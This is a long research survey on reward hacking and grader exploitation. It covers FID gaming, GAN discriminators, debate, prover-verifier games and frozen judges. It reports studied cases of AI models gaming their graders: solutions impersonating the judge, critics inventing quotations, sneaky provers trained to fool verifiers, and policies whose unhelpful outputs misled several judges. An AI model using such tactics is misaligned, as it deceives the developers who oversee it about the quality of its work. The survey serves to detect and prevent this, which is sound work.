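Inception-v3 learned its features by sorting images into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that ImageNet has no category for people or faces. When they mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most, those parts were often seat belts, bow ties and other things outside the face.

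They then lowered FID without changing the generator or any image. From 250,000 generated faces, they selected 50,000, allowing repeats, so that the features matched those of real faces as closely as possible. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major breakthrough, but the selected faces didn't look obviously better. The table shows how the same selection scored using features from other networks.

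| Network that supplied the features | How it was trained | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | On ImageNet categories | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | On ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | Without category labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | On images and their captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

ResNet-50 has a different design from Inception-v3, but its scores also showed part of the false improvement because it had learned the same categories. A second judge with separate weights is therefore not necessarily independent.

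The same thing can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet. Its FID on faces was similar to that of StyleGAN2, an established GAN, but its faces were visibly more distorted. People in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's faces, which also scored better on a version of FID based on CLIP. The discriminator probably trained the generator to reproduce ImageNet-related details, which improved its FID.

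#### Training directly on the measure

FID has more recently become a training objective. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained generators to minimise it and reached 0.72. Real images held out from the reference set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were more realistic than real ones. People still preferred real images to those from a closely related generator that scored 0.77.

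Training a smaller generator on FID cut its distance relative to held-out real images by 76% in Inception's features, but by only 10% in CLIP's. Its images improved, though less than those from generators trained on newer networks' features. Some of those generators had a worse FID after training than before. Yang and colleagues propose averaging over six networks and caution that this average should not replace human evaluation.

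*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of exploitation. Adding a single learned noise pattern to every generated image lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but made the images visibly worse. In an ordinary training run, the distance in Inception's features fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the distance in CLIP's features rose by 8.5%.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add a feature network that trains against the generator. The network learns features that make real and generated images look as different as possible, and the generator learns to remove the difference. On one generator, this lowered the average distance on three networks not used in training from 8.45 to 6.03. The researchers report that adding the same network with frozen weights made results worse, so the benefit came from updating it.

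The new network could also increase the distance without finding any new difference between the images, since multiplying all its features by 10 makes the distance 100 times as large. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have the same spread. Without this rescaling, the average distance on the three outside networks rose to 40.54. An opposed grader can therefore also earn its reward without becoming a better judge.

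### Critics and images kept out of training

Another option is to train a new judge from scratch on the generator's current images. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, 2017) trained an *independent critic* this way to give high scores to held-out real images and low scores to generated ones. They never used its scores to train the generator.

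Danihelka and colleagues then had the critic score the generator's training images and a separate test set of real images, neither of which the critic had been trained on. The training images were much closer to the generator's output than the test images were. The two sets should have been equally far from it if the generator had learned general features of faces, so the gap showed that the generator had overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of its training examples. They warn that looking at the images can be misleading in such cases.

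In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) point out that a model that memorises its training images beats leading generators on many standard measures. They recommend measures based on a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, using a large sample from the generator.

An independent critic might still favour generators trained by a similar method. Im, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, compared several such measures and found that GANs had no advantage when judged by the criterion they were trained on. Projected FastGAN was more closely linked to the measure used to judge it, FID, because FID and its discriminator both relied on features learned from ImageNet. A new critic also has the size limit that Arora and colleagues described, so it may miss a lack of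 variety.

#### Comparing three sets of scores

The discriminator's scores can also provide a warning. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained GANs on face datasets of different sizes. The discriminator scored real and generated images similarly at first, but the scores then moved apart. FID began to worsen at about the point where the two sets of scores no longer overlapped enough. This happened earlier with smaller datasets.

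Real images that the discriminator had not trained on revealed the cause. Their scores became more like those of generated images, so the discriminator was recognising its training examples instead of judging realism. Karras and colleagues turned this into a measure of overfitting:

r_v = (average training score − average held-out score) / (average training score − average generated score)

An r_v of 0 means no overfitting, and 1 means complete overfitting. If the average score is 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, then r_v = 3/4.

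When there are too few images to hold some back, a simpler measure is the share of training images the discriminator scores as positive minus the share it scores as negative. Karras and colleagues aimed to keep it at 0.6, or 80% positive and 20% negative. Whenever it rose above that, the system distorted more of the images shown to the discriminator, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, which made them harder to memorise. This stopped the overfitting across the collection sizes they tested, although quality still declined late in training with only 2,000 images.

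Without these distortions, the discriminator came to rely on a few features, so the generator could produce images that got those features right but were otherwise nonsensical. A shared blind spot can form this way even though the two networks have opposed losses.

A developer who retrains a language-model grader on labelled answers could make the same comparison by holding back some good answers from training. But r_v would not detect a grader that accepts everything, because all three average scores would be equal and the formula would give zero divided by zero.

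### Where the analogy with language-model graders holds

GANs and jointly trained language models share the problem of a grader that changes during training. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests the connection by training a language model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model, with a discriminator as grader. When the discriminator was frozen, the model began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, the system remained stable for thousands of steps.

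A GAN has two protections that self-rewarding training lacks. First, it trains on real data as well as generated images, and the training program tracks which are which, so the discriminator gets correct labels without manual labeling. Second, the generator and discriminator have opposed losses, so the discriminator is penalized for approving every image. If it gave every image a 0.99 probability of being real, its loss would be −log 0.99 − log 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 1.39 if it always returned ½. In self-rewarding training, a grader may receive no penalty for accepting a bad answer.

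Neither protection makes the discriminator check for correctness. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* explains that in the text version of the method, the teacher's responses take the place of real images, so the teacher's mistakes count as genuine examples.

Image generators lose the protections when their grader is a fixed reward model. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of reward and found that, with each one, the generators learned to produce unrealistic artefacts that still scored highly.

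*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) brings back the comparison with reference images. When generated images score higher on average than high-quality reference images, the system treats this as a possible sign of exploitation and retrains the reward model to tell the two apart. Developers of language models could run the same check with trusted reference answers, but it is less reliable for tasks on which the policy can surpass those answers, because a real improvement would also trigger it.

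## Debate and prover–verifier training

In debate, two language models compete with each other, whereas in image generation the policy competes with its grader. One model answers a question, and the other attacks that answer or defends a different one. The grader, which may be a person or a weaker model, acts as judge by reading the exchange and picking a winner. Each debater is rewarded when the judge picks it, so it gains by exposing the other's errors.

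### Why opposed rewards discourage collusion

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for the judge to settle alone. The game is zero-sum, so if one debater receives a share *r* of the reward, the other receives 1 − *r*. Two debaters therefore cannot both benefit from keeping quiet about a flaw, and whichever is losing does better by pointing it out. Two reviewers who earn points for matching reports don't have this incentive to reveal flaws.

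Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but warned that this could make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false.

The argument also assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and this assumption has to be tested. In a first experiment, the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The debaters were search programs, and the judge was a network that the researchers trained beforehand and then kept fixed. They thought training the judge together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test, because it requires knowing the truth during the game.

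Opposed rewards give a debater a reason to report errors but do not help it notice them. Irving and colleagues propose giving both debaters the same weights so that they are equally strong. Medical-image tests by Jin and colleagues suggest that this also makes the debaters likely to overlook the same errors. If both miss an error, the judge hears no objection, just as it would if the answer were correct.

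Debaters can also exploit the judge, because a false but persuasive objection earns as much reward as a true one. If developers retrain the judge on the outcomes of past debates, its labels are its own earlier verdicts, so retraining reinforces whatever persuaded it before.

Irving and colleagues also warn that once both debaters have become honest, they may lose the ability to point out lies, and one of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. A debate without objections may therefore mean that the answer is sound or that the critic has lost this ability.

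### Training debaters by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. Only the debaters could read the full story, and the judge saw just the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts and then kept fixed while the debaters trained. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's side.

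For comparison, they trained *consultants*, which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before and after training | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Judge accuracy | Rose by 4 points | No clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% |
| Correlation between win rates under two different judges | 0.98 | 0.51 |

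(The debaters' win rate is against other versions of the same model, and the consultants' is the share of cases in which the judge believed them. The drop in the consultants' quotations was barely significant.)

The consultants became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. Their success also carried over poorly to an untrained GPT-4o judge, which suggests that they had learned the weaknesses of the judge they trained against.

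Refutation seems to have contributed little to debate's advantage over a single consultant. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 77% with a debate, and 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers but could not see each other's speeches. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the evidence for both answers. The design also guaranteed that one debater defended the correct answer, so the two could not share a blind spot about it. Ordinary training lacks this protection because nobody can assign the right answer to one side.

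In an earlier study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues staged debates without training the debaters. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the study found a similar benefit for reading comprehension but not for other kinds of task.

### Letting the model choose its answer

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) removed the assigned sides. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model served as both solver and critic, using the same weights. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The baseline runs had no critic. The researchers used correct answers only for measurement.

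They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. With TP for right answers accepted, FP for wrong answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected and FN for right answers rejected, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the first section's example of 1,000 answers, the coefficient falls from 0.77 to 0.34 and the pass rate rises from 65% to 85% when the grader becomes more lenient.

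Without a critic, the reward rose while the coefficient and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed high much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Sustained accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch for solutions, so slower training may partly explain why the coefficient and accuracy stayed high longer.

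The baseline failure showed signs that a developer could have seen without knowing the correct answers. Partway through training, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Testing the reward on new problems would not have helped, because the reward carried over to unseen problems better under training with the judge than under training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, so a trick learned on the training problems also works on new ones.

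#### The critic's own exploits

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training teaches models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. The critic also learned to ignore an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because confirming them reduced its reward.

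When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic behaved worse, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question. The judge was easily swayed. Even so, the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy held up better than without a critic, and better still when the solver could reply. Apparently, even a dishonest critic can make it harder for wrong solutions to win. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which accuracy also rose but spurious critiques worsened exploitation of the judge.

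#### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic, and concluded that training the critic is essential. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimising the critic.

The group imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then increasingly favouring those that scored best with a fixed judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic countered this, and selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. The disagreement remains open because the main experiment covered only 28 problems, and selection on one problem at a time cannot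 show whether a model in real training would learn a trick that works across many problems.

The critic's ability relative to the judge's may matter more. Kenton and colleagues report that in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the debates involved no training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that shares the judge's blind spots lacks this advantage on the errors that matter most here.

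A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one. Such an argument needs evidence that the judge stays reliable on the tasks in question, but the training results above come from reading comprehension and mathematics. Results with AI judges also may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two and describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

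### Why the order of play matters

The judges in these experiments stayed fixed during training. Kenton and colleagues mention one study, by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), that fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from the strong debaters. *Prover–verifier games* also train the grader, but on correct labels.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover–verifier training. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth, while the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends it the coordinates of a blue plus if there is one, or of the most convincing patch if there isn't, and the verifier learns to check that location.

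A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can get it to output "yes" whenever the correct answer is "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can get it to output "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Soundness is a stronger requirement than a low false-positive rate on the current policy's outputs, because it covers every prover the policy might become.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits first, the prover looks for ways to fool it, so the verifier does best with a rule the prover cannot fool. If the prover commits first and the verifier adapts, the prover does best by revealing nothing.

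Suppose half the correct answers are "yes". The prover's loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the verifier's probability of "yes". A verifier that has adapted sets *q* to the true share of "yes" answers among the cases that produce each message, so *q* averages 0.5. If the messages carry no information, *q* is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the messages are informative, so that *q* is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the average loss is (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20. The prover therefore achieves a lower loss with uninformative messages.

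| Order of moves | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the problem, then prover | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both commit together, then the problem appears | A good equilibrium exists, but so does one in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem appears | The prover reveals nothing |
| Verifier sees the problem before committing | The verifier can give the right answer without learning to check anything |

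These theorems concern ideal players, and ordinary training may not reach the equilibria. For joint training, they support choosing verifiers that remain reliable as the policy adapts to them. A verifier that fits only the policy's past outputs may become unreliable once the policy adapts.

The prover's reward matters too. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) measured a similar effect in image classification: when the verifier was trained without an adversarial prover, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on one image set and 10.4% on another. A developer who checked only whether the verifier responded correctly to helpful evidence would have missed the problem.

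### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI, using school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, a verifier was first trained on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. A prover then trained against the fixed verifier in two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training data carried over. The labels in that data always came from the answer key.

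Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. The two roles shared weights, which might have held the sneaky one back, so the researchers also trained separate attackers. For verifiers built with one-hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. Verifiers ten times smaller were still exploitable several rounds later.

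Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. They could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. If so, building the policy and grader from the same base model is a risk even when the labels are correct.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) repeated the procedure with other models and several changes. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's score in eight passes through the data. This could mean that the verifier had become robust or that the sneaky prover was too weak.

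#### Effects on human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. When the prover trained only for correctness, people became slower and less accurate at checking its work. When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and more often correct, though less often correct than those of the prover trained only for correctness.

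People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions in a pilot study with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the effect is real, making a verifier harder to deceive doesn't guarantee that people can catch the errors it still misses.

#### Recognising the author instead of the error

The two roles can also develop different writing styles. Since most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are not, a verifier can score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tested for style differences by training a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. The classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round. Under a different reward rule, the styles stayed easy to distinguish,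 and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

Developers can run the same test on any grader whose good and bad training examples come from different sources. If a tiny classifier can separate the sources, high accuracy on those examples is weak evidence that the grader checks correctness.

### Signs to watch during training

*Win rates rise while judge accuracy does not.* The win rate in self-play can stay level while both sides change, so Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers and critics from different stages of training. Against a fixed critic, solvers won more often as training progressed, until about 40% of the way through. Developers can compare such gains with the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. If debaters keep winning more against earlier opponents but the judge becomes no more accurate, the debaters may be learning to persuade, as the consultants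 did.

*A shrinking advantage for the honest side.* On questions with known answers, developers can assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, then record how often the honest debater wins. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, this rate equaled judge accuracy, and it rose. In a prover–verifier game, developers can similarly count the training steps a sneaky prover needs to fool the verifier. If that number falls from round to round, the verifier is becoming easier to exploit.

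Developers can give the critic a fixed set of flawed solutions, some with planted errors, and record how often it identifies the flaw. A falling rate suggests the forgetting that Irving and colleagues described. The set should also include correct solutions, because counting objections alone can mislead. Suppose a critic reads 100 flawed solutions and 100 sound ones. Early in training, it objects to 60 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones, and later to 90 and 85. Its objections have risen from 70 to 175, but the chance that a criticised solution is flawed has dropped from 86% to 51%. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues may have changed in this way, since it often conceded early in training and rarely did later.

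## Checks by a frozen judge kept out of training

Most of the signs at the end of the previous section require questions with known answers, which many tasks lack. For those tasks, developers can use a frozen judge, a second grader that plays no part in the reward. It costs far less than human review, and the policy has not trained against it. But if it has the same blind spots as the training grader, the two will agree on wrong answers.

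### The procedure

1. Choose a judge that shares as little as possible with the policy and the training grader, including developer, base model and training data.
2. Fix its weights, prompt and sampling settings before training starts. Downloadable weights are safer than a hosted model, which its owner can change or withdraw.
3. Set aside prompts that training will not use. At regular intervals, have the current policy answer them and have both graders score the same answers.
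4. Plot the two scores and the difference between them.
5. Never use the frozen judge's scores to choose checkpoints, tune settings or filter data.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its outside judge only at evaluation time. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) instead scores its held-out prompts with the training judge. That is a weaker test, because an exploit learned in training can also work on new prompts.

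*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer with both judges every 20 training steps. It tracks the "overclaim fraction", which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the outside judge rejects, and the gap between the two judges' scores. The paper interprets only changes in the gap, not its size, because a judge that is always slightly harsher adds a constant to the gap. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) likewise measures exploitation as a rise from step 0, to exclude the judge's initial errors. Measuring changes removes only a bias that is the same for every answer. If the frozen judge favours long answers and training makes answers longer, its score will rise without any gain in quality.

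In joint training, a saved copy of the original grader can separate grader drift from answer drift. Let s₀ be the original grader, s_t the current one and f the frozen judge, and let E₀ and E_t be averages over the policy's answers at the start and at step *t*. The growth in the gap is

E_t[s_t − f] − E₀[s₀ − f] = E_t[s_t − s₀] + (E_t[s₀ − f] − E₀[s₀ − f])

The first term on the right is grader drift, measured on current answers. The second is answer drift, as far as the frozen judge can detect it. Suppose the grader passes 65% of answers at the start and the frozen judge passes 60%. Later the current grader passes 85%, the saved copy 70% and the frozen judge 62%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 23. Of those 18 extra points, 15 come from grader drift and 3 from answer drift.

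### How selection turns the check into a reward

A developer who uses the frozen judge to pick the best checkpoint is optimising against it, even though no gradient reaches the policy. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the judge's average score for each has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high. The developer will report an improvement that does not exist, and repeating the choice over many runs makes the error larger.

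Systematic errors do more harm, because selection favours whatever feature the judge overrates. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The share of chosen answers with an irrelevant keyword rose from 20% with one sample to 60% with 16, although the answering model's weights never changed.

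Adjusting the judge has a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's prompt reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. A developer who rewrites the frozen judge's prompt whenever its verdicts look wrong can fit it to a few familiar cases. If a project uses a judge to choose checkpoints, a different judge should do the final check.

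### Gains that only the training verifier could see

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested a frozen panel on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A verifier checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The main policy was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

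Three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, for evaluation only. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three models rejected.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
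|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench (medical runs) | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain | Rose until step 350, then held |

HealthBench is a separate test of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation.

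Some of the rise could have a less worrying cause. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few genuine new credits, so false credits that come and go by chance make up a larger share of the new ones. The decline on HealthBench suggests that this doesn't explain all of the rise.

The panel's own accuracy is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 and the strong verifier scored 80, so when the panel and the strong verifier disagree, it is not clear that the panel is right. The weak verifier scored only a few points lower, at 75 to 76, yet training against it went much worse. The experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, so the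 comparison does not measure the panel's accuracy on answers that training has optimised.

The verifiers also made similar kinds of mistakes. They credited criteria that the answer only partly met, treated unstated content as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Both verifiers come from OpenAI, as does one panel member, GPT-5.4. An error counted only if all three panel members rejected the criterion, so any mistakes GPT-5.4 shared with the verifiers would lower the reported rate.

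#### A measure that needs no second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric C into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers *o* to each of 300 questions *x*. They then compute how likely the same policy would be to write each answer with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(*o* | *x*) − log π(*o* | *x*, C)] / (length of *o* in tokens)

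If the tokens of these answers have an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, Δ is −0.3. Δ approaches zero as the policy learns to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifiers, Δ and the panel's score both peaked partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the weak-verifier medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Longer answers do not explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where Δ stalled.

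Δ compares the policy only with itself. If the policy has learned something false, it will probably write the same falsehood with or without the rubric, so Δ can approach zero while the error remains. Δ can show that the policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires, but it cannot reveal an error that the policy and grader share. Mahmoud and colleagues tested Δ only with fixed verifiers and trained each configuration once.

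#### Accurate verification of an incomplete rubric

A verifier can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

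On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong.

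A frozen judge that receives the training rubric can test only whether the training grader applied it correctly. It needs different instructions to test the rubric itself. The same limitation weakens HealthBench as a check, since 76% of its own rubric weight rewards the presence of content.

### When the frozen judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more serious failure. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores, then used these smaller judges to reward policies during training. The gold-standard judge took no direct part in the policies' training and graded them on 1,000 separate prompts.

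Some of the smaller judges learned to output only a score, and the frozen check worked as intended with these judges. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from the judge they had trained against, even on the separate prompts, while their scores from the gold judge fell.

Other judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against these judges earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. An outside benchmark, Arena-Hard, seemed to confirm the improvement. It uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. On its creative-writing part, an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, above much larger models, including Gemini 2.5.

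The researchers then read 100 of this policy's outputs. All of them were unhelpful and contained text that misled the judge about their quality. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target this pattern did not help. Three judges with different weights, using two scoring formats between them, still rated the policy highly.

The gold judge was frozen but not independent, because the training judges had learned from its reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues also trained judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against those judges scored well with the training judge but poorly with the gold judge. On ordinary answers, the two kinds of four-billion-parameter judge had agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. An agreement test before policy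 training would therefore not have predicted which kind would lead to the hidden failure.

That does not explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled, since it had no known part in the training. It may share the gold judge's weakness because both come from the same developer, or the weakness may be common among language models. There was one warning sign in the scores when the gold judge's ratings, after rising slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, began rising much faster. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. A sudden rise in the frozen judge's score is therefore a reason to read some outputs as well as a reason for confidence.

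### Accurate judges can still amplify a bias

In *Alignment Tampering*, a judge can reward a keyword while judging quality correctly. Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained a Qwen model so that, on prompts containing "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. Anyone who chose the better answer would also tend to choose the one with the keyword.

Four reward models from other research groups then chose among the model's answers. Between otherwise similar answers, all four preferred the one without the keyword. The keyword still became more common among the chosen answers as the number of samples grew, because answers containing it tended to be better. Comparing the four reward models with one another would not have revealed the problem.

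Further tests support this explanation. The share of answers with the keyword still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better, but it did not rise when the two kinds of answer were equally good. The experimenters also reproduced the effect with promotion of particular brands, political propaganda and statements favouring the model's own survival, using reward models trained on the biased model's outputs.

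Retraining the grader on new outputs was a poor remedy for the bias. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds of retraining as in the first, and retraining clearly suppressed it only in the fifth and last round, when quality also improved more slowly. A detection method that checked whether answers formed two distinct clusters had a false-positive rate of 56%.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into the model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. If a developer can name the bias, the obvious check is to count how often it appears at each checkpoint. A frozen judge that rates overall quality cannot measure the bias separately, because it correctly prefers the better answer, biased or not.

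### Measuring whether two judges make the same mistakes

Two accurate judges often agree because both are usually right, so the useful comparison is how often they agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. This rate was higher for pairs of models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models.

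Another approach corrects the overall rate of agreement for chance. *Error consistency* counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with what their accuracies a₁ and a₂ would produce if their errors were independent:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match in this way on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models assign to each option. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

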